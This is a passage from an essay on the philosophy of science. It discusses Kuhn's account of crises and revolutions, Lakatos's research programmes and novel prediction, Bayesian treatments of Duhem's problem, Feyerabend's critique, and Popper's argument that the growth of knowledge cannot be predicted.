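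If a field's best scientists keep failing to resolve the anomaly, they start modifying the paradigm, each in a different way, until they no longer agree on what the paradigm is. Kuhn called this a crisis. During a crisis, scientists try experiments just to see what will happen, argue about philosophy and complain. In 1925 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli wrote to a friend that physics was so confused that he wished he had been a film comedian. Less than five months later, Pauli said that Werner Heisenberg's new mechanics had given him back his "hope and joy in life".

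A crisis can end without a revolution. Someone may solve the problem by the old methods, or the field may leave it for a later generation with better tools. Otherwise a rival paradigm appears, and a struggle over its acceptance begins.

### The chemical revolution

In the mid-eighteenth century, most chemists believed that combustible things contain a substance called phlogiston and give it off as they burn. They thought a metal was an earth combined with phlogiston, and that metals resembled one another because they all contained it. The theory also explained why air in a closed vessel shrinks when something burns in it, because phlogiston supposedly spoiled the air's elasticity.

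Chemists who accepted the phlogiston theory did the research that undermined it. They had long thought that air was the only gas and that samples differed only in their impurities. In 1756 Joseph Black showed that "fixed air", now called carbon dioxide, differs consistently from ordinary air. Henry Cavendish, Joseph Priestley and Carl Wilhelm Scheele developed ways to tell more gases apart. Kuhn wrote that by the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of the theory as chemists studying gases.

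Another problem was that some metals gain weight when roasted, although they were supposed to lose phlogiston. Chemists had known this for centuries without worrying about it, since roasting changes a metal's colour and texture and might change its weight too. It became harder to ignore once they used balances routinely, collected the gases from their reactions and accepted, following Newton, that more weight means more matter. Some suggested that phlogiston might have negative weight, others that something else entered the metal as phlogiston left. In 1772 Antoine Lavoisier deposited a sealed note with the French Academy recording his belief that burning bodies absorb part of the atmosphere.

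In his chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, Kuhn asked who discovered oxygen and when, and argued that there is no exact answer. Scheele prepared it first but published too late to affect events. In 1774 Priestley collected the gas released by heated red oxide of mercury and took it for nitrous oxide. The next year he decided it was air with less phlogiston than usual. Lavoisier, who may have had a hint from Priestley, reported in 1775 that it was ordinary air in a purer state. By 1777 he had concluded it was a distinct gas and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere.

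Priestley had a sample of oxygen without knowing what it was, but if impure samples count, so did anyone who had ever bottled air. Lavoisier came closer, yet he believed to the end of his life that oxygen gas was a "principle of acidity" combined with caloric, the supposed substance of heat. Chemists didn't give up the principle of acidity until after 1810, or caloric until the 1860s, and by then oxygen had long been a standard substance. Kuhn concluded that such a discovery takes time because scientists must recognise both that something exists and what it is. He made an exception for discoveries that theory had led scientists to expect.

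Even the routine laboratory test hindered the discovery. Both men tested their gas by shaking two volumes of it with one volume of nitric oxide over water. Ordinary air left about one volume of gas, and bad air left more. The new gas also left about one volume, so both men identified it as air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found that almost nothing was left.

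Lavoisier's oxygen theory of combustion became the basis of a new chemistry. Most of his contemporaries accepted it within a decade, but not Priestley, who never did. Some of Priestley's arguments were good, since the combustion of hydrogen favoured phlogiston until chemists learned what water is made of. Under the new system, chemists could no longer explain why metals are so alike, but for much of the nineteenth century they did not count such failures against a theory. They worked on new puzzles instead, including the weights of atoms after John Dalton proposed his atomic theory.

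The episode does not fit Kuhn's sequence neatly. By Kuhn's own dating, Lavoisier deposited his note less than a year after the first thorough study of weight gain, and before Priestley's publications had revealed how much trouble the study of gases was in. Lavoisier was already working toward a new theory while the crisis was still developing.

### Incommensurability

Priestley and Lavoisier could not settle their dispute by pointing at the gas, because they disagreed about what it was. Kuhn called rival paradigms incommensurable, a word from geometry, where the side and the diagonal of a square have no common measure. Supporters of rival paradigms disagree about which problems a theory has to solve. Newton's opponents wanted to know what causes gravity, while his followers eventually stopped expecting his theory to explain it. Supporters of rival paradigms also use the same words in different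 senses. Before Copernicus, people took "earth" to mean, in part, something that stays still, so a moving earth sounded mad to them. Kuhn said that the two sides work "in different worlds". An Aristotelian saw a weight on a string falling slowly under constraint, while Galileo saw a pendulum repeating its motion.

This led him to reject the view, which Popper shared with most physicists, that Newton's mechanics is a limiting case of special relativity. If a body's speed *v* is small compared with the speed of light *c*, so that *(v/c)²* is close to zero, Einstein's equations turn into equations that look like Newton's. But their *m* still stands for Einstein's mass, which is convertible with energy, while Newton's mass is conserved. Kuhn thought that this argument explains why Newton's laws worked but does not derive them from Einstein's.

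The argument concerns meaning more than prediction. The two theories' predictions agree at low speeds whatever *m* means, so the argument doesn't affect Popper's requirement that a new theory match the old one's successes. But a forecaster can't assume that the successor to today's physics will keep its account of what exists or which questions need answers.

Popper thought Kuhn exaggerated the difficulty. He wrote that even languages as different as English and Hopi can be translated, and that people do learn both. In his postscript, Kuhn came much closer to this view. He explained that communication across a revolution is partial, and that the two sides can act as translators, finding the words that cause trouble and using everyday language to work out what the other side would say. But he still thought that a person can translate a theory, and even be persuaded by it, without learning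 to think in it, as some physicists who met relativity in middle age found.

### Why shared values do not settle the choice

In a 1973 lecture, "Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice", Kuhn listed five qualities that scientists look for in a theory:

- Accuracy: its consequences agree with observation.
- Consistency: it contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories.
- Scope: it reaches beyond the facts that it was designed to explain.
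- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unrelated.
- Fruitfulness: it leads to new findings.

Kuhn thought every scientist should care about all five values, but that two scientists who do can still choose different theories. They may disagree about how a value applies. For an astronomer calculating a planet's position, Copernicus's system was no easier to use than Ptolemy's. But for someone who only wanted to explain the broad features of planetary motion, Copernicus's system was simpler because it needed one circle per planet, while Ptolemy's needed two. The values can also conflict. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the day required a stationary Earth, and scientists have no agreed way to weigh consistency against simplicity. Accuracy did not settle the choice either, since Copernicus's predictions were no more accurate than Ptolemy's until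 Johannes Kepler improved them.

In 1962 Kuhn described changing paradigms as a conversion, and wrote that someone who adopts a new one early must do so on faith. Philosophers including Israel Scheffler and Dudley Shapere accused him of making science subjective, as Lakatos did with his remark about mob psychology. Kuhn answered that theory choice involves persuasion, and that persuasion needs good reasons. Two people who disagree about a proof can go back over the steps until one of them finds his mistake. When they disagree about theories, they may disagree about the premises, so neither may have made a mistake, but each can still give reasons that the other ought to take seriously. In time most of the field will find one set of reasons decisive.

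Kuhn's answer is good, but his critics hadn't simply misread him. In 1962 he wrote that a historian will never find the point at which resistance to a new paradigm becomes illogical or unscientific. By 1969 he was saying that when enough arguments have accumulated, only "blind stubbornness" can explain continued resistance. The later view is more believable, and in it Kuhn concedes an important point to his critics, that the reasons can end up overwhelmingly on one side. Early in a dispute, however, scientists with the same values and evidence can disagree, and researchers have since used computer simulations to study how such disagreements resolve.

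### Progress without a destination

Kuhn thought normal science is cumulative, and that its progress is partly a matter of perspective. When no rival school questions the foundations, every solved problem counts as a gain. He admitted that theologians who share a doctrine also make progress in this sense. Scientists move faster, in his view, because they work only for each other and choose problems they expect to solve, whereas doctors and engineers often have to take on whatever is urgent.

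Progress through revolutions was harder to explain. The winners naturally see their victory as progress, and they write the textbooks, so Kuhn conceded that the history scientists learn somewhat resembles the rewritten history in George Orwell's *1984*. But he thought progress was more than the winners' opinion, because scientists set two conditions for accepting a new paradigm. It has to solve some recognised problem that nobody can solve in any other way, and it has to promise to keep most of the old paradigm's ability to solve problems. Some explanations are lost, such as the chemists' account of why metals are alike, and specialties often become narrower, but the number of solved problems and the precision of the solutions keep growing.

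Kuhn saw no need to claim that scientists are getting closer to the truth. Seventeenth-century physicists had rejected explanations that rested on innate tendencies. Newton's successors came to accept gravity as innate, but Einstein then explained it, making physics more like that of Newton's predecessors in this respect. Kuhn compared the growth of science to Darwinian evolution, in which organisms become more specialised without heading towards any goal. Science likewise evolves away from what people knew before.

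Anyone who accepts Niiniluoto's account can object that predictions improved throughout these reversals, and that theories getting closer to the truth would explain the improvement. Kuhn had no competing explanation. He said that the world must have special characteristics for science to be possible, but left open what they are.

In "The Road since Structure", his 1990 address to the Philosophy of Science Association, Kuhn took the biological comparison further and likened revolutions to the formation of species. After a revolution there are usually more specialties than before, because one has branched off or because a new one, such as molecular biology, has formed where two others overlap. Differences in vocabulary then keep specialists apart, much as the inability to interbreed keeps species apart. On this view, incommensurability is a normal result of specialisation, and specialisation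 makes knowledge more powerful. A forecaster could reasonably expect the number of specialties to keep rising but could not describe the new ones in advance, just as a biologist could not describe species that have yet to evolve.

### Recognising a crisis before the revolution

Kuhn claimed that the symptoms of crisis do not depend on whether a revolution follows. If he was right, an observer could recognise a crisis and expect that change might be coming. But this is difficult because the symptoms come in degrees. Kuhn wrote that every puzzle can look like a counter-instance from another point of view. For example, the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz treated the failure to detect motion through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, as a puzzle within existing physics, while Einstein saw it as evidence that this physics was wrong.

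John Watkins raised a related objection in his reply to Kuhn in London. If scientists always tolerate some anomalies, there must be a level at which they stop, and Kuhn had not said what it is. Watkins also doubted that a new paradigm could appear all at once, as Kuhn had suggested when he wrote that it sometimes comes to someone in the middle of the night. A theory that can compete with an established one takes a long time to develop, so somebody must be working on it while everyone is supposed to be doing normal science. If Watkins was right, anyone hoping to foresee a revolution should pay attention to dissenters even when most scientists in the field seem content.

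Popper agreed that normal science exists, though he considered it a danger, but denied that one paradigm usually dominates a field. His example was the theory of matter, in which atomic and continuous theories had competed since antiquity. In a field like that, arguments about fundamentals are routine, so they can't be a sign of crisis. Kuhn replied that until about 1920 the theory of matter did not belong to any one community, and that several groups used it as a tool. The reply is fair, but it means that an observer must work out who belongs to a community, from conferences, correspondence and citations, before judging whether it is in crisis.

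The philosopher Stephen Toulmin compared Kuhn's revolutions to the catastrophes that early geologists had invoked to explain sudden breaks in the fossil record. Later geologists found that the breaks were so small and numerous that they amounted to gradual change, and Toulmin expected the same to prove true of revolutions. Kuhn's postscript gave this view some support, since he accepted there that a revolution might involve fewer than twenty-five people and go unnoticed by everyone else. He kept the distinction between normal and revolutionary change by insisting that a change is revolutionary only for a particular group. But outsiders are unlikely to notice a crisis in such a small group. Kuhn also withdrew the claim that crisis always comes first, calling it only the usual prelude. He added that a new instrument or law from one specialty can cause a crisis in another, which people watching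 only the affected field would not foresee.

Another problem with Kuhn's evidence is that he found his crises by starting from revolutions and looking back, so his book doesn't show how often a crisis leads to one. He did identify one crisis while it was happening, writing in 1962 that the best illustrations of research in a crisis came from current work on fields and fundamental particles. He was right that physics was in trouble, and many physicists in the 1960s expected to abandon quantum field theory as an account of the force that holds the atomic nucleus together. But in the 1970s they solved the problem within quantum field theory, using it to build the Standard Model, which is still their basic theory of particles.

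Even when scientists recognise a crisis, they have few hints of what will replace the paradigm, and Kuhn thought that how someone invents a new one might always remain "inscrutable". Einstein, however, could see that several anomalies were connected before he had a replacement for classical mechanics. Kuhn also believed that the inventors are almost always young or new to the field, though he said this needed systematic study. In his preface he proposed a more measurable sign of revolution, a shift in the literature that scientists cite in their footnotes, which others have since looked for in publication data.

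## Lakatos: competing research programmes

Lakatos agreed with Kuhn that scientists keep working on theories whose predictions have failed, and thought they are often right to. But he wanted a standard that anyone could apply to the results, so that the fate of a theory would not depend on a community's loyalties. He thought Popper had failed to supply one because Popper judged theories one at a time. In papers collected after his death as *The Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1978), he judged a series of theories by how each one improved on the last.

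### The hard core and the protective belt

A research programme is a series of theories that share a hard core, a few central claims that its adherents have decided not to give up. In Newton's programme these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016, revised June 2026) notes that these laws alone do not predict what we will see in the night sky.

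To get predictions, astronomers must add auxiliary hypotheses, which Lakatos called the programme's protective belt. As Duhem had pointed out, logic doesn't show which assumption is to blame when a prediction fails. The programme's *negative heuristic* is the rule that its adherents must look for the fault in the belt. Its *positive heuristic* is a partly worked-out plan for developing the belt. When a planet strays from its ellipse, for example, astronomers following the positive heuristic of Newton's programme look for another body pulling on it.

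Chemists defended a hard core in this way for most of the nineteenth century. In 1815 the English physician William Prout proposed that all atoms are compounds of hydrogen atoms, which would make every element's atomic weight a whole number. The Belgian chemist Jean Stas then measured the atomic weight of chlorine as about 35.5. This refuted Prout only if Stas's chlorine was a single pure substance, and Prout's followers could question whether chemical purification guaranteed that. In the early twentieth century Frederick Soddy and others found that atoms of one element can differ in weight. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms weighing about 35 and 37.

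Lakatos thought a hard core was open to criticism. Its adherents decide to treat it as irrefutable, and they may have to reverse that decision if the programme stops leading them to new facts.

### Two conditions for progress

Lakatos set two conditions for a progressive programme. It is theoretically progressive if each new theory keeps the successes of the previous one and also predicts some novel fact. It is empirically progressive if observation confirms some of these predictions. A programme that fails either condition is degenerating. Lakatos required theoretical progress at every step but empirical progress only now and then, so a programme can survive a long run of failed predictions.

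These conditions let Lakatos define ad hoc changes more precisely. He counted a change as ad hoc if it explained away a failure without predicting anything new, or if its new predictions all failed, as happened with a theory of radiation that Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater published in 1924. He also counted a change as ad hoc if its predictions succeeded but it did not follow from the positive heuristic. He used this third kind to explain why Max Planck was dissatisfied with his own first radiation formula of 1900, which fitted the measurements but seemed arbitrary to him.

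A programme can degenerate without anyone abandoning it. For Lakatos, the objective reason to abandon a programme is a rival that explains its successes and predicts more. By 1925 physicists were patching Bohr's model of the atom with assumptions such as a spinning electron whose surface would have to move faster than light. Louis de Broglie had meanwhile proposed that matter behaves like waves. His theory explained Bohr's rules for the electron's orbits and led to the discovery that electrons diffract, as light does.

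Lakatos thought it a coincidence that de Broglie's paper appeared while Bohr's programme was degenerating, and he wondered what would have happened if de Broglie had published in 1914. He saw Kuhn's normal science as just a programme that had gained a monopoly, which he thought seldom happened and never lasted long. He explained Kuhn's crises as the mood of scientists whose programme is degenerating and who have no rival programme to turn to. If he was right, someone watching for a revolution should compare programmes rather than wait for signs of despair.

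### What counts as a novel prediction

Both conditions depend on what "novel" means, and philosophers have revised the definition three times. Under the oldest definition, a fact is novel if nobody knew it when the theory predicted it. In a letter of 1678, Leibniz praised hypotheses that predict such facts. John Stuart Mill objected in 1843 that a theory should not gain support merely because the facts that confirm it were discovered later. The definition is also too easy to meet, since someone who believes that all swans are white can meet it by predicting that the next swan will be white, which everyone else expects too.

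Lakatos therefore also required the fact to be unexpected, meaning improbable or even impossible according to the rival theories and the general knowledge of the time. Einstein's prediction that light bends near the Sun easily met this requirement. But the definition still excluded facts that scientists already knew, such as the motion of Mercury, which astronomers had been unable to explain for more than fifty years when Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it in 1915. The explanation thus earned Einstein's programme no credit, although most physicists thought it one of his greatest successes. Admitting every known fact that the rivals could not explain would have been too lenient, because anyone could then have added an assumption designed to fit Mercury and claimed a novel prediction.

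In 1973 Lakatos's colleague Elie Zahar proposed that a known fact can count as novel if the theory's author did not use it in building the theory. Lakatos accepted this in a paper on Copernicus that he wrote with Zahar. They argued that Einstein's explanation of Mercury's motion was an unintended by-product of his work on other problems.

A drawback of Zahar's definition is that it makes the strength of the evidence depend on the scientist's biography. Einstein told a friend in a 1907 letter that he hoped a relativistic theory of gravitation would explain Mercury's orbit. If hoping to explain a fact is the same as using it, then Mercury's orbit does not count after all. The philosopher Neil Thomason made a similar objection about Copernicus in 1992. Copernicus certainly wanted to explain why planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky, so Zahar's definition should give him no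 credit for explaining this.

Vincenzo Crupi proposes a solution in *Proofs and Research Programmes*, a centenary volume on Lakatos edited by Frigg, Alexander and colleagues (2025). He looks at the logic, regardless of what the scientist had in mind. A known fact F strongly supports a theory if the theory alone does not entail F but does so when combined with some other observed facts E, and if E and F are logically independent of each other. The theory then explains why E and F go together. Crupi compares this with how statisticians fit a model to part of their data and test it on the rest.

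One of his examples concerns Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, which always move backwards when they are opposite the Sun in the sky. Observers also sometimes see these planets at a right angle to the Sun. For Copernicus, this means that they orbit outside the Earth, so they must seem to go backwards as the Earth overtakes them. The basic claims of Ptolemy's system do not connect the two facts, so his followers had to adjust each planet's circles to fit. Crupi finds nine such facts and concludes that early Copernicans had good evidence, whereas many historians have held that they were lucky to be right.

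Crupi's conclusion depends on what he counts as the core of each programme. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe held that the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, and this arrangement makes the same connections as Copernicus's. Crupi treats it as one version of the Ptolemaic core, so that core gets no credit for the connections. A historian who treated Brahe's arrangement as a separate core would find the contest much closer.

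Crupi's definition is the most defensible of the four, but it makes novelty a poor guide to foresight. Lakatos said explicitly that he used "prediction" to include explaining facts already known. Copernicus's programme could therefore be progressive by explaining observations that astronomers had been making since antiquity. Historians would have to determine whether scientists actually give novel predictions extra credit.

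### Neptune and Vulcan

Le Verrier used the positive heuristic of Newton's programme twice and succeeded once. By 1845 Uranus was about two minutes of arc from its calculated position, roughly a fifteenth of the Moon's apparent width. On 23 September 1846 Galle found Neptune within one degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted.

The rest of the prediction was much less accurate. Le Verrier put the planet about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, with an orbit lasting 217 years. Neptune is 30 times as far away and takes 165 years to complete an orbit. He also gave it about twice its true mass. He got the direction right because Uranus had overtaken Neptune in the early 1820s, and the change in its speed around that time showed where the pull was coming from. A heavier planet farther away would have affected Uranus in much the same way.

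In 1859 Le Verrier applied the same reasoning to Mercury. The point of a planet's orbit nearest the Sun, its perihelion, moves slowly round the Sun. He calculated that Mercury's perihelion moved 565 seconds of arc a century, of which the pull of the known planets explained 527. The other 38 would add up to one degree in about 9,500 years. Later astronomers revised the unexplained part to about 43 seconds a century.

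Le Verrier proposed that one or more small bodies circled the Sun inside Mercury's orbit. A French country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, then reported that he had seen a dark spot cross the Sun. Le Verrier concluded that it was a planet, Vulcan, and calculated that its year was just under 20 days. He estimated its mass at only about a seventeenth of Mercury's, far too little to explain the anomaly without many others like it. He expected Vulcan to cross the Sun again in March 1877, but observers watched and saw nothing. He still believed in the planet when he died that September.

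Some astronomers were willing to change the hard core. In 1894 the American Asaph Hall showed that the anomaly would disappear if gravity weakened with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Later work on the Moon's motion ruled this out. In 1915 Einstein obtained 43 seconds a century from general relativity, without an extra planet or adjustable number.

In both cases astronomers could use the heuristic to decide in advance what kind of explanation to try and roughly where to point their telescopes. An onlooker could also foresee that they would next search for an unseen body. But nobody could have used the heuristic, or Popper's rule about auxiliary hypotheses, to predict that the search would succeed for Uranus and fail for Mercury. An astronomer who expected a second Neptune in 1860 was reasoning well from the record, because the same method had just produced the programme's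 greatest success. Einstein's explanation lay outside the Newtonian heuristic because it replaced Newton's law of gravitation.

### How much a failed prediction should count

Lakatos allowed scientists to protect the hard core, but he did not explain why it should remain more credible than the belt after a failure. The philosopher Jon Dorling tried to explain this with probabilities in *Bayesian Personalism, the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes, and Duhem's Problem* (1979). He treated a probability as a scientist's degree of belief and used Bayes's theorem to update it. The scientist multiplies each possibility's initial probability (the prior) by the probability of the observation if that possibility is true, then rescales the products to add up to 1. The rescaled products are the posteriors.

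Dorling's example was the Moon, which appears to be gradually speeding up. In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace seemed to have explained this from Newton's theory. Adams, one of the two men who had predicted Neptune, later found an oversight in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected calculation no longer matched the observations. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that the tides and similar influences have no noticeable effect on the Earth's rotation. If the Earth's rotation slows, the days grow longer and the Moon seems to travel farther in each one.

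Dorling (1982) redid the calculation in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*. He gave Newton's theory, T, a prior of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption, A, a prior of 0.6, and treated them as independent. T and A together rule out the observed result. If A is false, some unknown influence is at work, and Dorling put its chance of producing an effect of the right size and direction at 1 in 20. If T is false and A is true, only a rival theory could account for the effect. He guessed that about one-fiftieth of the probability scientists gave to rivals belonged to theories that predict such an effect at all, so the chance of the observed result was 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 in 1,000.

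| Newton's theory (T) | Auxiliary (A) | Prior | Probability of the result | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| true | false | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.897 |
| false | true | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |
| false | false | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.100 |

Dividing each product by their total, 0.02006, gives the last column. T is true in the first two rows, so its posterior is 0.897, only slightly below its prior of 0.9. A is true in the first and third rows, so its probability falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

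T survives even if it starts out less probable than A. When Dorling exchanged the priors, giving T 0.6 and A 0.9, T fell only to 0.56, while A fell to 0.067. The result depends mainly on the figure of one-fiftieth, which means that nearly all of T's rivals would fit the Moon's motion as badly as T does.

The same arithmetic shows why Mercury's anomalous orbit counted little against Newton's theory until Einstein had an alternative. Suppose an astronomer assigns a prior of 0.9 to Newton's theory and 0.99 to the assumption that no unseen matter near the Sun is disturbing Mercury. If only one-fiftieth of the rival theories would predict the anomaly, the probability of Newton's theory falls to 0.75. If the rivals as a whole made the anomaly as likely as unseen matter would, it falls to about 0.08. This agrees well with Lakatos's 1968 claim that only Einstein's theory made scientists reject Newton's,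 even if Mercury had already refuted it.

Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, called the calculation a homework problem because Dorling knew which assumption astronomers had blamed and found numbers that gave the same answer. A scientist who exchanged the roles of T and A throughout could use the same theorem to conclude that Newton's theory was at fault, though Dorling showed that exchanging the priors alone is not enough. Mayo also objected that a misfit between theory and observation is no evidence that the tides are responsible. At most it shows that astronomers had not yet ruled them out, and to show more than that they needed separate tests of the tides' effect.

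Mayo is right that an astronomer cannot use the calculation to find where the fault lies. It does explain how reasonable people could blame the belt without being dogmatic, which is what Lakatos needed. It is less useful for foreseeing discoveries, because the crucial number covers theories that nobody has yet thought of. An astronomer in 1880 could see that no known rival to Newton's theory explained Mercury's orbit well, but she could not estimate how likely someone was to invent one that did.

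### Can a heuristic show what is coming?

Lakatos thought that a good positive heuristic sets out the order of problems in advance. His main example was Newton's work on the planets, which he described as a series of models:

1. A single planet, treated as a point, moves round a fixed Sun that is also a point.
2. The Sun and the planet both move round their common centre of gravity, as Newton's third law requires.
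3. Several planets move round the Sun without attracting each other.
4. The Sun and planets are balls instead of points.
5. The balls spin and wobble.
6. The planets attract each other.
7. The planets bulge instead of being perfectly round.

Lakatos argued that observation did not prompt these changes. Newton knew that his first model was false, and he knew more or less how he would have to replace it. Most of the puzzles were therefore "foreseeable" from the beginning, and the hard part was the mathematics. Lakatos wrote that Newton began to look more anxiously at the facts only at the sixth model. He thought the mathematics of the fourth model had delayed the *Principia* by more than a decade.

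Hans Reichenbach, following Florian Cajori, told this story differently. He wrote that Newton put his theory aside because a poor figure for the size of the Earth made it conflict with observation. Lakatos also believed in writing "rational reconstructions", histories that bring out the logic of a development, and he once joked that actual history is often a caricature of them. His list shows that a theory can determine a sensible order of problems, whether or not Newton followed that exact order.

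Peter Urbach, a student and later colleague of Lakatos, went further in a 1978 essay, "The Objective Promise of a Research Programme". If a programme's heuristic is a plan, people can examine it before they see the results. Urbach argued that a programme has more promise if it specifies which problems to take up next and supplies methods for solving them than if its adherents have to invent each step. He called this promise objective because it depends on the plan, not on anyone's enthusiasm for it. If he was right, Lakatos could give Kuhn the thing Kuhn had asked for, a way to choose between programmes at the time rather than in hindsight.

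A programme's plan is a good guide to how much work the programme will generate. In 1700 a mathematician could reasonably have forecast that Newton's followers would spend decades on the mutual attractions of the planets. It is much less clear that a detailed plan makes success more likely. The Newtonian plan was just as detailed when it led astronomers to predict Vulcan, a planet that does not exist, as when it led them to Neptune. Lakatos wrote that "the growth of a research programme cannot be predicted", because it may stimulate auxiliary theories that nobody can foresee.

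In 1974, with Lakatos's encouragement, Urbach himself compared two programmes for explaining why some groups score higher than others on IQ tests. He judged that the programme based on heredity was progressive and that its rival, based on environment, was degenerating. In 1987 James Flynn reported that scores in fourteen countries had risen greatly from one generation to the next. Parents and children belong to the same genetic population, so heredity could not explain the rise, and environment could evidently cause large differences between groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Urbach's study "something of an 'own goal'" for Lakatos's method. The study mostly assessed the two programmes' past records, so it was not a direct test of the argument about promise. Still, even a careful appraisal of which programme is ahead can be out of date within thirteen years.

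### Appraisal after the event

Lakatos accepted that such reversals happen. He wrote that "one can be 'wise' only after the event." Thomas Young claimed in 1802 that his double-slit experiment decided between the wave and particle theories of light, but other scientists agreed only after Augustin-Jean Fresnel had developed the wave theory much further. The theory that heat consists of the motion of particles lagged behind its rival for decades, until Einstein and Marian Smoluchowski used it to explain Brownian motion in 1905 and 1906. Lakatos concluded that scientists should shelter a young programme from a powerful rival for a while, as long as the programme would count as progress if the rival did not exist.

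Lakatos was similarly lenient towards old programmes. A losing programme can compete again if one new version of it makes novel predictions and some of them come true. He had once believed that programmes reach a natural saturation point, and if they did, an observer could look for signs of it. He later dropped the idea, arguing that nobody can set a limit to human ingenuity or to the luck that sometimes helps false theories succeed. He even accepted that, with enough resourcefulness and luck, scientists can defend any theory progressively for a long time.

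This limits what a forecaster can learn from the two conditions. She can use them to tell which programme is doing better today, but a programme that seems to be degenerating may be about to recover, as Prout's did. Lakatos offered no estimate of how often this happens or how long it takes. Such an estimate would require counting many programmes, including those historians have forgotten because they never recovered.

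### Feyerabend's objection and Lakatos's reply

Feyerabend saw that these allowances threatened the whole method. He argued that if a programme may degenerate for any length of time and then recover, a scientist can never be wrong to stay with it, so the standards forbid nothing. They can guide scientists only if they include a time limit, and any limit would have ended some programmes shortly before they recovered. He called the standards "verbal ornaments" and dedicated *Against Method* (1975) to Lakatos as a friend and "fellow-anarchist".

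The objection was part of a wider argument that science follows no single method. Feyerabend's favourite case was Galileo, who defended a moving Earth although the evidence of the senses seemed to be against him. A stone dropped from a tower lands at its foot, and most people thought a moving Earth would leave it behind. Galileo also relied on the telescope when, as Lakatos agreed, hardly any theory explained why anyone should trust it. Feyerabend thought Galileo won people over partly by rhetorical tricks. If the best scientists broke every rule philosophers have proposed, "anything goes" is the only rule that excludes none of their work.

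This is a strong argument against rules without exceptions. It is weaker against rules of thumb, because a rule that great scientists have sometimes broken may still be right most of the time. Such a rule would be useful to someone deciding where to work or trying to forecast which programme will lead in ten years. But neither man tried to measure how often any rule had been right, and Lakatos claimed more than that his standards usually worked.

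Lakatos replied that Feyerabend and Kuhn had confused appraising a programme with advising scientists what to do. In his view, a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme even after a rival has overtaken it, but may not hide its record. He wrote that the scores of both sides must be "recorded and publicly displayed at all times". He thought it rational to take a risk but irrational to deceive oneself about it.

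The reply is reasonable as a rule of honesty, and it does forbid something adherents of failing programmes often do, which is deny that their programmes are failing. But Lakatos went beyond appraisal to practical advice. He wrote that journal editors should refuse to publish most papers by adherents of degenerating programmes, and that research foundations should refuse to fund them. This brings back the danger that Feyerabend had described, because a programme without journals or funds is much less likely to recover. Lakatos planned a full answer to *Against Method* but died in 1974, before the book came out. The Stanford entry notes that his surviving letters contain threats to demolish Feyerabend but no counterargument, and it still counts the dilemma as an open problem.

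We can use the public score to judge what to expect only if we make a further assumption. Lakatos had urged Popper to accept a "whiff of 'inductivism'", a principle that theories which pass severe tests are likely to be closer to the truth. The Stanford entry points out that Lakatos needs a similar principle himself, because a programme's past progress does not entail that its theories are nearer the truth or that it will keep its lead. Lakatos admitted this, writing that without some inductive principle science would be "a mere game".

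## The argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

Kuhn and Lakatos both doubted that anyone could foresee where research would lead, but neither tried to prove it. Popper did. His target was historicism, his name for the view that history follows patterns or laws from which people can predict its course. Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism was his main example. *The Poverty of Historicism* came out as a book in 1957, although Popper had worked out most of its arguments by 1935. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his admission in the preface that those arguments had shown only that historicism is a poor method. He then gave what he considered a refutation, in five steps:

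1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history, a science of society that would correspond to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore historicists have a mistaken aim, and historicism collapses.

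McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates the reasoning with Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to bring mass starvation but could not have known what people would later learn about producing food. Marx's forecast also left out new knowledge, including what capitalists learned from his own book about the faults in capitalism that they could correct.

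Popper allowed that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. He claimed only that nobody can predict historical developments to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences them. His argument therefore leaves much of social science alone, but it applies directly to forecasting discoveries, which means predicting the growth of knowledge itself. Whether it rules out such forecasts depends on whether Popper was right about the second step, that the future growth of scientific knowledge cannot be predicted.

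### Popper's two reasons

Popper thought it almost self-evident that nobody can anticipate today what people will first learn tomorrow. For example, if someone in 1957 had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper accepted that this argument is not a logical proof, but said he had worked one out separately.

Popper had been developing his views on prediction in physics for some years. The Online Archive of California lists a paper on indeterminism that he read to the British Society for the History of Science in November 1948 and published in expanded form in 1950. His full treatment is in *The Open Universe*, published in 1982. Reviewing it in the London Review of Books, the biologist John Maynard Smith explained that Popper first meant the material as an appendix to the English translation of *The Logic of Scientific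 Discovery*, but the appendix grew longer than the book.

Popper set out to prove that no scientific predictor, whether a human scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. For example, a computer cannot tell us by one o'clock a result that it will first reach at two, because it would then have reached the result by one.

1. What the computer does before two depends on everything that happens inside it until then, including its work on the forecast.
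2. A complete calculation would therefore need the finished forecast among its data, but the computer has no finished forecast until the calculation is over.
3. If it just runs through the steps it is going to take anyway, it can do so no faster than it will take them, and it gets the answer at two.
4. If it finds a short cut and prints the answer at one, it has reached the result at one, and the request was impossible to meet.

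The encyclopedia entry *Self-Prediction* describes the difficulty in the second step as an infinite regress, in which the calculation can never fully account for its own effects. The regress does not stop astronomers from predicting a supernova, because their predictions have no effect on the star. Forecasts about science fall in between, because a confident forecast about a field may draw researchers into it, but many forecasts go unread.

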